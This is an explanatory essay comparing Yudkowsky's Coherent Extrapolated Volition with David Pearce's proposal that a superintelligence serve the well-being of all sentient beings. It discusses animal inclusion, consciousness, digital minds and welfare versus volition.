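# David Pearce's Sentience-Friendly Superintelligence and Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition

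## The two proposals: humanity's extrapolated wishes and the well-being of all sentience

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) and sentience-friendly superintelligence are rival proposals for what a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses humans in every ability, should try to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, proposed CEV in 2004. Under CEV, the machine would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and thought better. David Pearce, a British philosopher, thinks the machine should serve the well-being of every creature that can feel. He thinks a goal drawn from human wishes alone is biased towards one species. Neither proposal explains how to build such a machine.

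### Why anyone would have to state a goal

An optimiser pursues the target its makers actually gave it, which may not be the one they intended. If they train it to make humans smile, it may end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Even a very intelligent machine, then, may not work out for itself what is worth doing. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalls assuming otherwise at sixteen, when he believed that a very powerful self-improving AI would turn out well if people built it and let it go. He later considered this a huge blunder.

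Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the normative problem (which values should an AI have?) from the technical problem (how do we make it act on them?), and note that the normative one has had much less attention. In 2004, Yudkowsky thought the technical problem should generally take priority, and he compared arguing about the goal to planning the victory party before the revolution. But he also thought that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail completely if it chose its goal badly.

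Yudkowsky calls success "Friendly AI," meaning a very powerful AI whose goals make it good for humanity. "Friendly" does not refer to a warm personality. He remarks that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate.

Yudkowsky argues that any list of good principles we write down will be too short. In his example, what humans care about is represented as a sum, U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) and so on, with one term for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. If programmers copy the first ten terms perfectly, they still leave out U₁₁ through U₂₄₅, and a powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever they left out. He illustrates this with the science fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and distress but disregard their liberty. He wanted the machine to look for the missing terms in human minds, where they already exist.

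### How CEV would work

Coherent Extrapolated Volition rests on a distinction between a decision and a volition. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him. Extrapolation means working out what someone would want under better conditions than their present ones.

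CEV does this for a whole population, and one can break it into four steps.

The machine starts from an extrapolation base, the set of beings whose volitions it will extrapolate and combine. For Yudkowsky, this is all living humans, about six billion people when he was writing. The machine models each person's mind instead of taking a poll. Each model is as detailed as the later steps need, and perhaps comes from a readout of the person's brain.

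Next it extrapolates each model. Yudkowsky defines our volition as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished ...", and had done more of our growing up together. The first condition applies to the diamond example, and the second to the plan Fred would drop after another week's thought. The third is more contentious. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but wishes he were a person who hated nobody and would later be horrified at having done it, the killing is not part of his volition. The fourth requires the machine to model how people influence one another, since nobody forms their values in isolation. Two further clauses apply the test to the procedure itself, so that it counts only the desires people would want it to count.

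The machine then looks for coherence, which means strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions without strong disagreement against it. This is not a majority vote, since a firm, clear preference in 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one in 60%. Three quantities reduce the weight of an extrapolated wish:

- *Spread* is unpredictability in what the person would come to want.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got the banana.
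- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Finally, the AI acts only where it finds that people's extrapolated wishes agree. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion has taken place, quotes Yudkowsky on this point. The word "coherent" tells the AI to leave alone the matters on which human wishes disagree, and doesn't promise that they will agree. Nearly everyone, on reflection, would object to being turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. They would not converge on a pizza topping, so it should leave that choice to them. The AI also needs less agreement to block something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves turn out to prize cheesecake, that is a reason to stop people from destroying all the cheesecake, but a poor reason to make anyone eat it.

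Yudkowsky's proposal is only loosely specified. He calls spread, muddle and distance ad hoc, and gives no formula for weighing them. Partway through the essay, he downgrades his rules about coherence and influence to provisional ones. His grounds for expecting agreement are also thin. He argues that better knowledge removes disputes over fact, and that rival hatreds cancel out while the goodwill of a Gandhi and a Martin Luther King adds up. He also guesses that most people wish to be better than they are, but calls this guess "worthless reasoning". If human wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt is meant to fail visibly and do no harm.

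CEV is provisional partly by design. Yudkowsky calls it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to determine what procedure humanity would want in its place. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI, or no AI at all.

### What Yudkowsky hoped to avoid

Most of the design of Coherent Extrapolated Volition comes from the worry that whoever builds the first superintelligence will make their own mistakes permanent. An American of 1800 might well have vetoed the America of 2000 if given the chance, and Yudkowsky supposes that a better future would shock us just as much. So the procedure has to allow for moral growth. He wants it to find the common practices that our wiser selves would recognise as crimes, and his list of candidates includes keeping chimpanzees in cages.

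Yudkowsky also wanted to deny the programmers any special say. His test is to imagine that technically brilliant members of al-Qaeda are writing the AI and sincerely fear getting it wrong. We would presumably advise them not to trust their present convictions, to extrapolate what they would think if they knew more, and to include everybody, not only Muslims. Yudkowsky says he should then take the same advice. A procedure that everyone could recommend to their enemies might also give people less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

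Yudkowsky acknowledges that this restraint carries a risk. CEV contains no bill of rights because he thinks that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. If most of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, it could vote for a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them. He calls this "a real possibility". The only safeguard he will consider is a Last Judge, a person who can approve or reject the predicted outcome but not edit it. He also leaves the people in the base to decide whether other animals should have a say. They can choose, on a later round, to extend citizenship to chimpanzees.

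### Where Yudkowsky and MIRI stand now

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the 2004 essay. Neither he nor MIRI is currently trying to build towards CEV.

Yudkowsky had already made CEV a more distant goal in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia entry that he and others edited until August 2023. The entry still presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, provided that one can reliably align it with a very complicated target, but as far too hard for a first attempt. It recommends that the first such machine be a "Task AGI" with a limited job, and presents CEV as something people might agree in advance to try afterwards.

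Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in a 2023 note. He accepted that Thomas Cederborg had found a flaw in one way of bargaining between volitions, in which each person's fallback, if talks fail, is an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want Hell for everyone else, that the other 99% would provide Heaven, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the fallback is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so the 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky added that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways", even with a long time to deliberate.

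MIRI's priorities have also changed. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that it did technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and has since worked to raise an alarm about the race to superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky helped write, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade and calls for an aggressive policy response. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), MIRI staff propose a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances and keep today's safe applications available. As of June 2026, MIRI was still working to persuade policymakers and the public that a global halt is necessary (MIRI, *Announcing*, 2026).

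MIRI is asking governments to prevent anyone, for now, from building any machine that could run CEV. Pearce objects to CEV as an ideal, which nobody at MIRI is about to put into practice.

### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

Pearce came to AI through biology. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), an online manifesto, he proposed that humanity use genetic engineering and other biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. Sentience is the capacity for experience, above all for feeling good or bad. He thinks social reform can't abolish suffering alone because of the hedonic treadmill, in which mood tends to drift back to an inherited baseline whatever happens to us. He therefore wants to change the baseline itself.

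Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, sketches how suffering might end. Parents first screen embryos and later edit them, and they tend to choose children with a happier disposition, so selection begins to favour happiness. Adults edit their own genes too. Eventually unpleasant experience becomes physically impossible because the molecular machinery for it is gone.

Pearce acknowledges that this would be difficult. One of his examples is the "Doogie" mouse, to which the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave extra copies of a gene for a brain receptor. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain, and blocking the receptor reduces both pain and learning. Pearce suggests that a person who made the same change might add a low-pain variant of another gene, SCN9A, to compensate, but he admits that such complications would multiply. The mice don't seem to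 me to support optimism about a quick fix, and Pearce himself expects cumulative change through the germline to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

The same essay applies the project to AI. Pearce expects biological minds to improve themselves using ordinary AI as a tool, whereas Yudkowsky expected software to improve itself. Pearce doubts that digital computers will ever feel anything, and he uses the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" only for a mind that understands feelings as well as formal facts.

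Pearce (2020) challenges Yudkowsky's vocabulary most explicitly in a later essay, *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, where he says he will use "Friendly AI" to mean sentience-friendly AI unless he specifies otherwise. This definition changes which futures count as success. A superintelligence that gave every human a splendid life but left the factory farms running could count as Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, if that was what humanity's extrapolated volition wanted, but not in Pearce's.

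It is less clear what sentience-friendliness requires beyond that. Pearce lists several candidates, from a high-tech version of the Jain ideal of harming no living thing to "utilitronium", matter arranged for maximum bliss, which would replace all existing life. He recommends a milder option, which is to raise every being's baseline mood and leave most of its preferences as they are. In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, a set of undated slides, Pearce takes as his minimum the Transhumanist Declaration's commitment to the well-being of all sentience, which covers humans, other animals and any future artificial minds. He starts from feeling because, he holds, nothing inherently matters without the experience of pleasure and pain.

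### Two choices and four possible goals

Pearce's proposal differs from CEV in who counts and what about them counts. It covers all sentient beings rather than only humans, and it is welfare-based rather than volition-based. A volition-based goal concerns what those beings want or would want, while a welfare-based goal concerns how well their lives go, which for Pearce means how they feel. The two choices are independent, so there are four possible goals.

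| | Volition: what they would want | Welfare: how well their lives go |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | Yudkowsky's CEV | A superintelligence that maximises human well-being |
| **All sentient beings** | Sentientist CEV | Pearce's sentience-friendly superintelligence |

The robots in *With Folded Hands* are a bad attempt at promoting human well-being, because they keep people safe and comfortable but ignore their wishes. Sentientist CEV, which the philosopher Adrià Moret proposed in 2023, would extrapolate the volitions of every affected sentient being.

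These two choices need separate arguments, though it is easy to suppose that settling one settles the other. If a pig's suffering matters as much as a toddler's, that is a reason to count more than just humans, but it leaves open whether to protect the pig's feelings or its extrapolated wishes. Similarly, recoiling from a universe of utilitronium gives someone a reason to doubt Pearce's focus on well-being, but doesn't by itself justify excluding the pig.

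The table sorts goals by what they take into account directly, but the results could overlap a good deal. CEV would protect animals if enough people, on reflection, strongly wanted that, so the animals' protection depends on what humans turn out to want. Pearce's recalibration would keep most human preferences because they are compatible with feeling well.

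## Deciding whose interests count

CEV's extrapolation base includes every living human, even newborn babies, but excludes other animals, such as pigs. Pearce thinks this exclusion is a prejudice that later generations will find as ugly as racism. Yudkowsky thinks a humans-only base is the fairest starting point that people could agree on, and expects pigs to fare well under CEV if they matter morally.

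### Pearce's charge of species bias

Pearce suggests that "human-friendly superintelligence" may one day sound as odd as "Aryan-friendly superintelligence". He imagines a world where the Nazis won the Second World War and their AI researchers earnestly warn complacent colleagues that machines might not be Aryan-friendly. His argument has the following steps, including a second premise that he needs but doesn't state.

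1. A factory-farmed pig is at least as sentient as a toddler who cannot yet speak.
2. The toddler's interests count because the toddler is sentient, whatever species the toddler belongs to.
3. So the pig's interests count too, and for the same reason.
4. A goal that takes direct account of the toddler and not of the pig therefore draws an arbitrary line.

One objection is that the toddler will grow into someone who can reason and the pig won't. Pearce answers that some toddlers have a progressive disorder and will never be able to, and we don't love them any less. That seems to me a good answer to the argument from potential, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that being human matters in itself, to whom Pearce offers only the comparison with racism.

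The comparison with an Aryan-friendly machine doesn't quite fit CEV. Most of us would picture such a machine serving Aryans and treating everyone else as expendable, but CEV contains no instruction to treat pigs that way. A being can affect the machine's goal through its own wishes, or benefit because those whose wishes shape the goal care about it. Under CEV a toddler is protected in both ways, while a pig has to rely on human concern.

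The fair comparison is with a machine that extrapolates only the volition of Aryans. They might renounce racism once they knew more, and everyone else might then be fine, but nobody else would want to rely on that. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, makes this point with "men-CEV", which extrapolates only the volition of men, and "CEO-CEV", which extrapolates only that of the head of the laboratory that builds the machine. Women would do well under men-CEV only as far as men, on reflection, cared about them. Moret thinks the risk that men would not care enough is the most plausible reason to reject men-CEV, and animals face the same risk from humans under CEV.

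Women would also object to men-CEV because they have their own views about the future and men have no right to decide for them. This objection doesn't apply to pigs, which have no such views as far as anyone knows. But pigs left out of CEV still face the danger that their interests will be neglected, as women would under men-CEV. The size of that danger depends on how far we can trust extrapolated humans.

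### Would wiser humans protect animals anyway?

Yudkowsky and his fellow editors argue on Arbital that an animal-rights activist doesn't need to seize control of CEV. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them almost anything else, so even a small group that strongly opposed the harm should be able to prevent it. Better knowledge may also lead people to care about more beings, since many people brought up to believe in racial hierarchy have changed their minds after argument and experience.

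Some of Pearce's own remarks support this reply. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), answering viewers of a German television discussion, he describes most people as weakly benevolent as long as kindness requires no sacrifice. He doubts they would choose to keep wild animals suffering once biotechnology made the suffering optional. If he is right, a procedure that extrapolates human wishes has a good chance of finding the same benevolence.

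Moret is less hopeful. He cites psychological research in which people care more about those close and similar to them, and he treats factory farming as evidence about our character. If men had kept women in the conditions of a factory farm and killed most of them before adulthood, we would trust men-CEV less than we do in our world, and Moret thinks we should trust CEV less for the same reason.

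The evidence from farming seems weaker to me than it looks in this comparison. People who buy cheap bacon mostly avoid thinking about the pig, and extrapolation is supposed to remove that kind of ignorance. A superintelligence could also make bacon without raising or killing pigs.

Wild animals are a harder case. A young animal can starve without anyone having been cruel to it, and many people love nature as it is. Some of them might still want to live among unmodified animals however long they reflected. CEV makes it easier to block something than to bring it about, so a determined minority might stop the farms but fail to get the AI to rebuild ecosystems, because people who love wilderness could block that.

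In *CEV: A Utilitarian Critique*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, discussed why we can't assume that CEV would deal with wild-animal suffering. According to an update to the essay, by 2013–2014 he had grown more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV as a compromise between people with different values, but he remained apprehensive about what it might conclude.

Moret also worries about s-risks, events that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Humans might seed other planets with wildlife because they enjoy nature, or run simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain suffering creatures. He thinks non-humans are more exposed to such outcomes than excluded humans would be, because copying a digital mind may take few resources, wild populations sustain themselves, and humans in agony can say so or resist. Moret doesn't quantify these risks. His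 argument requires only that they are more than negligible, which makes it hard to refute but also hard to weigh against the risks of his own proposal.

### The case for a human base

Putting animals in CEV's extrapolation base could be worse than leaving them out, even if CEV might then fail them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky and his co-editors point out that we could be wrong to think mammals matter morally, in which case including them at the start may make the mistake permanent. If we are right, they argue, our extrapolated volitions will decide to include them anyway.

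Moret answers that a non-negligible chance of sentience is enough to include a being in the extrapolation base, because some chance of harm is worse than none. This doesn't quite answer the objection, which is about which mistake we could later undo. A base of only humans can be expanded to include animals later, but if animals were already included, any decision to remove them would have to count their volitions. But if extrapolated humans turned out to be indifferent to animals, nothing in CEV would correct them. The Arbital entry holds that, in that case, including animals wasn't right. Pearce has no reason to accept this, since he thinks suffering is bad for any being that experiences it, whatever humans conclude.

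The editors also worry about what extrapolated animals might want. In their example, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world in which they become God-Emperors and rule over other suffering animals. Moret considers the related fear that predators' taste for violence would influence the result. He replies that prey would be included too, and that the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest wish any creature can have.

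The worry about horrors applies to humans as well, since most of them might turn out to be selfish even on reflection. Arbital proposes a safeguard for that case:

- The AI extrapolates everyone, then separately extrapolates the people who contributed to the project. The contributors' extrapolated volition can approve or reject the general result but can't edit it.
- If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out any volition that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
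- If the contributors' volition rejects that result too, the AI shuts down.

The same check could catch a horrible result from a base that included animals. The editors see this and ask why one shouldn't try an animal CEV first, with the contributors' check in place. Their case then shifts from the risk of a horrible result to the claim that "everyone gets an extrapolated vote" is a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on because it stands out from the alternatives. Animals aren't sponsoring the project and won't turn against it if it leaves them out, as people might. On this view, someone who wants animals protected should use some of their own share of influence to protect them, as others will use theirs for other things.

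This is a serious practical argument. If animal advocates can add pigs before the bargaining begins, religious believers can ask to add God and traditionalists their ancestors, and people no longer have a simple agreement. People who can't agree on a goal may race to build the machine first, which could be worse for both pigs and people.

But the boundary is less obvious than the argument requires. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry lists several rivals: one share for each living person, one for each creature whose volition we could plausibly extrapolate, shares in proportion to present influence, and shares for everyone who has ever lived. The commenter doubts that any of them stands out enough to settle the dispute. Equal shares would also take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to refuse.

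CEV doesn't consistently follow the logic of bargaining, either. Its base includes very young children and uncontacted tribes, who have no say over what anyone builds. The editors defend this partly by saying that leaving out powerless living people would make the builders "jerks". They add that these people will be present in the future that the machine shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that a simpler boundary is better. A pig is also alive and powerless, and may also be present in that future, so only the relatives' possible offence and the simpler boundary count against including it.

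Moret presses this point by appealing to the democratic principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He notes that people in an earlier century, drawing the boundary by intuition, would have left out many powerless humans. Pearce's charge therefore stands as a moral complaint about whom CEV includes. Someone who accepts the complaint may still have a reason to start with humans, because of the need for agreement, and hope that they will extend the vote to others.

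### Can anyone extrapolate a dog?

It is also unclear whether CEV could include animals at all. Yudkowsky defines it in part as extrapolating our wishes in the way that we would wish. A dog presumably has no wishes about how its own wishes should be extrapolated. The problem is more severe for *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with about 300 nerve cells, whose goals hardly change as it learns. It may make no sense to ask what the worm would want on reflection.

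Moret replies that humans, like squirrels, can't work out their own extrapolated volitions. In both cases the AI would build a model of the mind and improve the model, leaving the actual human or squirrel unchanged. If this is possible for a human brain, it should be possible for a simpler one. He adds that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones.

This shows that a machine could compute something, but it's less clear that the result would be the squirrel's own volition. When the AI extrapolates Fred, who hates Steve and wishes he didn't, it can use Fred's own standards to decide which changes are improvements. A squirrel has no such standards, so the designers would have to supply them, and different upgrades might produce very different squirrels. A toddler lacks them too, but the extrapolation could at least follow the familiar path of growing up.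 The desire to avoid pain needs no extrapolation, and for the simplest animals it may be the only part of the exercise we can trust.

### Are pigs conscious?

All of this assumes that pigs have experiences. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense*, a hostile essay, says Yudkowsky believes that newborn babies, chickens and other animals we eat are probably not conscious. According to a summary attached to the essay, his criterion is the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection.

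Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, explains a similar doubt in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021). Consciousness looks to him like a huge, strange mechanism connected to many other things in the human brain. A simpler version might lack large parts of it and do a different job. Bensinger also quotes a summary of work by the researcher Barbara Finlay, who proposes that humans evolved to feel more pain than other animals because humans can expect help when they show it.

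Part of Bensinger's evidence is that people often report frightening dreams but almost never dreams of severe pain, which might mean that agony requires something close to a normal waking human mind. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that dreams may contain invented sights and sounds but not invented signals from inside the body, and Bensinger accepted this as a reason to put less weight on the dreams. Tomasik cited a paper that reports pain in about 1% of healthy people's dreams and about 30% of the dreams of patients in acute, severe pain. He also compared Bensinger's position to loving piston steam engines and taking no interest in any other engine, since human self-awareness may be one elaborate version of something that other animals do more simply.

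Pearce says he doubts that a pig, a cow or a fish is conscious no more than he doubts that a toddler is. Elsewhere he argues that our most intense feelings come from the limbic system, an evolutionarily old part of the brain that we share with other mammals, rather than from the structures that handle grammar. He would like to test whether another being is conscious by linking two brains through a reversible bridge, modelled on the connection between the brains of the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan.

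Scientific opinion has been moving in his direction. More than 500 scientists and philosophers have signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), though prominent sceptics remain, including the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Peter Carruthers. How much an animal can feel is far less settled. Anima International, an animal advocacy organisation, cites estimates by the research group Rethink Priorities that put a pig's capacity for pleasure and suffering between 0.005 and 1.031 times a human's, with a median of 0.515.

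So Pearce is overconfident when he says that a pig is *at least* as sentient as a toddler. This doesn't undermine his case for counting the pig's interests, because even a small fraction of a toddler's sentience would be a reason to give them some weight. Yudkowsky's reported view does little to justify CEV's boundary. If neither newborn babies nor pigs are conscious, consciousness can't be the reason for including the babies and excluding the pigs.

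### Sentientist CEV

Moret's alternative extends CEV's procedure to all sentient beings, present and future. He would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which covers nearly all animals and possible digital minds.

If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create vast numbers of digital minds with trivially easy wishes, satisfy those, and neglect everyone else. Under Moret's rule, the AI instead serves the beings who exist now and adds new ones as they come into existence. Those already in the base would know the rule and could refuse to create a flood of easily pleased minds. If someone did create suffering creatures, the creatures' own wishes would immediately count in favour of stopping it. However, this protects them only once they exist, and only if the AI recognises that they are sentient.

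Another fear is that humans would be outnumbered. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every human, so their interests would far outweigh ours if each ant counted as much as a person. When readers raised this, Moret suggested weighting each being by the probability that it is sentient, multiplied by the strength its interests would have if it were. But Rethink Priorities' median estimate for a shrimp is 0.031 of a human, and if ants had the same figure, they would together still outweigh humanity by more than 75,000 to one.

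Moret also answered that extrapolated ants might want something quite different from what ants want now, and that the AI would look for an outcome that suited everyone. It would sacrifice humans only if it could find no better arrangement. He thought this unlikely but not impossible, and said the readers' comments had made him less confident about implementing the proposal.

Moret claims only that there are strong reasons for Sentientist CEV, which might be outweighed by other reasons. An AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and fail to notice that they were suffering. An error that reversed the AI's goal would be worst of all, because the AI would then work against the wishes of every sentient being. People who preferred ordinary CEV might also fight the proposal, and the backlash could leave animals worse off than if nobody had tried. That last worry seems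 to me the most pressing, because many people would refuse to share power with insects.

### Why Pearce leaves out digital computers

In practice, Moret's "all sentient beings" covers more than Pearce's, because Pearce thinks digital minds are impossible, though he would count one if it could exist. His reason is the binding problem, the question of how separate events in a brain make up one experience. When you watch a football match, you see several players at once in a single scene. If each of your brain's 86 billion neurons had only its own separate experience, there would be no single subject to see the match.

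In *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, the writer Magnus Vinding interviews Pearce and breaks his argument into steps. Our experience is unified. If physics describes everything that exists, and minds are physical, then something physical must be unified in the same way. The bits in a digital computer are separate, and have to be for the program to run. Even if every 1 and 0 were replaced with a speck of experience, Pearce argues, running the program would still produce only separate specks, however fast or complicated it was. He thinks only a quantum coherent state, in which the parts form a single physical state, could supply the unity, and he conjectures that brains contain such states.

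The conjecture's obvious weakness is that such states in the brain presumably last femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) or less, as Pearce concedes, when milliseconds would be the natural fit. He hopes experiments will settle the matter. As Vinding notes, someone could accept that a mind needs physical unity but be undecided about whether quantum coherence provides it. Someone could also deny that a mind needs a matching physical unity, as people who think the right computation is enough for a mind must.

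If Pearce is right, a sentience-friendly superintelligence can run any number of simulations without hurting anyone. If he is wrong, it could ignore more suffering than every farm on Earth has caused. Before a May 2025 talk in London at AI for Animals, a conference series on what AI will mean for other species, Pearce wrote that he might be "catastrophically wrong" and that sceptics like him need to be sure they aren't making a terrible moral error. Moret's rule of including anything with a real chance of sentience looks like the safer policy, even for someone who finds Pearce's argument persuasive.

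### Animals and the goals of current AI

In recent talks, Pearce has proposed a large role for AI in helping animals. At the Berkeley conference in March 2025, he proposed a "pan-species welfare state" in which genetic engineering would turn predators into herbivores, fertility control would replace starvation in limiting populations, and AI would watch over every cubic metre of the planet. In London, he considered suffering on other worlds, which he thinks only digital AI could ever reach. He thinks a machine without feelings could reliably detect sentience and treat sentient beings kindly if its builders had a sound theory of consciousness, which nobody has yet.

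Other advocates have grown less confident that alignment will take care of animals. The essay *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* describes what its author believed about a decade earlier. The author expected the solution to alignment to look like CEV and felt fairly sure that extrapolated human values would condemn factory farming and take wild-animal suffering seriously. As the title indicates, the author no longer thinks aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings.

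Anima International asks for the smallest set of values that would make an AI-run future good for animals. Its newsletter writer is 98% confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, 85% confident that it should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and 70% confident that it should work to end the slaughter of animals for food, clothing and research. The more specific an instruction is, the more the writer would prefer to let a wiser machine decide. But the writer doesn't expect a machine to develop compassion for animals on its own, since many intelligent and fair-minded humans haven't.

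Present training methods can't teach such fine distinctions. Anthropic trains its Claude models on written principles. Anima International quotes one under which Claude should match its confidence to the evidence, even where official bodies disagree. That might affect what Claude says about whether pigs can suffer, but it doesn't settle how much a pig's suffering should weigh against cheaper food. The newsletter's writer doubts that Anthropic's method could set such weights precisely.

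A project the writer managed found a similar gap in current models. Most called animal welfare important when asked directly. They differed most in whether they would defend it when it conflicted with something else or when a user pushed back.

The newsletter's tentative answer is to teach AI to extend compassion and fairness to anything capable of suffering or autonomy, whatever it is made of. That would include pigs, as Pearce wants, and also digital minds, which he doesn't believe in. It leaves open whether the AI should protect a pig's feelings or its preferences.

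## Deciding what to protect: welfare or volition

Protecting feelings and protecting preferences can lead to very different futures for both humans and pigs. Pearce thinks that pleasure and pain are what ultimately matter and that human wishes are too confused to guide a machine. His critics reply that people want more than good feelings, and that a machine built to maximise good feelings might not need people.

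### The pleasure-pain axis

Pearce asks us to imagine a universe physically just like ours in which nobody has any experiences. Some of its inhabitants fall into boiling oil, and its surgeons still give patients anaesthetics, but the anaesthetics are a waste of money because nothing matters to anyone there. He thinks nobody in our world can make sense of the thought "I'm in unbearable agony, and my agony doesn't matter."

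Pearce concludes that the pleasure-pain axis, which runs from agony through hedonic zero to bliss, is the world's "inbuilt metric of (dis)value". The phrase comes from Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview marking thirty years since the manifesto of that name. Pearce thinks evolution on another planet couldn't produce creatures for whom agony was good and bliss was bad.

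Some philosophers defend a similar view. According to *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, creatures without good or bad feelings might still seek some things and avoid others, but they would have no idea what it meant for something to be worth seeking. The traditional objection, from David Hume, is that how an experience feels is a fact about how the world is, and one can't derive from it how the world ought to be. Bloomfield goes further in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure* and argues that pain and pleasure have only instrumental value, which comes from their evolutionary function. That is hard to accept for nerve pain that warns of nothing, which still seems bad.

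But even if agony is bad in itself, other things might be good or bad in themselves too. Imagining a universe without experiences shows at most that nothing matters unless somebody can feel. A mother has to be conscious to care about her daughter, but she cares about the daughter herself.

Pearce's second argument, in *David Pearce on Hedonic Moral Realism*, a letter that a LessWrong user posted with his permission, is based on depression. Severely depressed people may be unable to value anything except relief. Successful treatment lets them value life again without determining what they value, so Pearce calls good mood the "engine" of value. This is a strong reason to care about mood, but it doesn't show that recovered patients value their friends only for the mood that friends produce.

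The letter answers *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009), which describes how many details a moral theory leaves open when someone tries to build it into a machine. Pearce thinks feelings have a practical advantage here, because preferences differ endlessly between people and cultures, whereas scientists can measure pleasure. He separates wanting, which depends on dopamine, from liking, which depends on the brain's mu-opioid receptors, especially in two "hotspots" that take up about a cubic centimetre in humans. He predicts that volunteers who have never tried opioids will agree, once given them, that heroin feels better than methadone and methadone better than codeine. For other animals, he would measure how hard they work to get each drug.

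These tests show less than Pearce needs. Even if everyone ranks heroin above codeine, your heroin high may not be as good as mine, and a machine would need to compare them before it could add our pleasures together. The animal test has a different problem, because effort measures wanting, which Pearce has just distinguished from liking. He told Joy about starving rats that won't cross an electrified grid for food but will cross it to stimulate their own dopamine systems. By his distinction, the rats may want the stimulation desperately without enjoying it much.

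### Could human wishes guide a machine?

Pearce objects that most people's core beliefs, from theology to intuitive physics, are largely false, muddled or contradictory. He doesn't see how anyone could combine them into one coherent goal.

Extrapolation is meant to correct the false beliefs. Yudkowsky doesn't ask the machine to resolve the contradictions. If the first attempt found no agreement, he would let the designers try a few other reasonable settings, such as extrapolating further, but they couldn't create agreement where there was none.

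CEV might then do very little. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, expects extrapolated people to agree on food, shelter and company but not on politics, economics or morality. He doubts that a neo-Nazi and a social justice warrior would converge however long they reflected, so the superintelligence would be unable to act on many important questions. Yudkowsky might not mind, since he guessed that people would want "emergency first aid" for civilisation and would prefer to do the rest themselves. A machine that prevented extinction and then stayed out of politics would still be well worth having.

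Pearce also foresees a regress. Even if nearly everyone signed up to CEV, they would disagree about what it requires. Reconciling their interpretations would require a "meta-CEV", and it isn't clear who would run that. He compares CEV to Rousseau's "General Will", the common will that citizens supposedly share, which is just as hard to determine.

Yudkowsky's reply relies on CEV being only a starting procedure. Defining wisdom as what you would mean by it if you were wiser is circular, but you can ask what you would mean if you knew more and thought faster, put the question again to that improved self, and continue until the answer stops changing. This ends the regress, but it doesn't make the starting point neutral. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. His response is "Whatever", as long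 as the world ends up a nice place to live, though people whose religion or liberty depended on the choice would probably care more about it.

Welfare also needs interpreting. In his slides, Pearce asks how far above hedonic zero life should be, whether well-being should be solitary or social, and whether it should be "intelligent or orgasmic". People who all endorsed the well-being of all sentience would still answer differently, and somebody would have to reconcile their answers too. A machine could avoid most of these questions by producing as much pleasure as possible, but that leads to utilitronium.

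### Would better-informed people choose bliss?

Pearce suspects that CEV might lead to utilitronium anyway. If psychological hedonism is roughly right and people ultimately seek only pleasure, humans who knew more might ask to become utilitronium, which would defeat the purpose of CEV. He quotes a "wise junkie" who warned people off heroin because it is "too good". Pure bliss would be far better than heroin, and unlike the junkie, we would never regret it.

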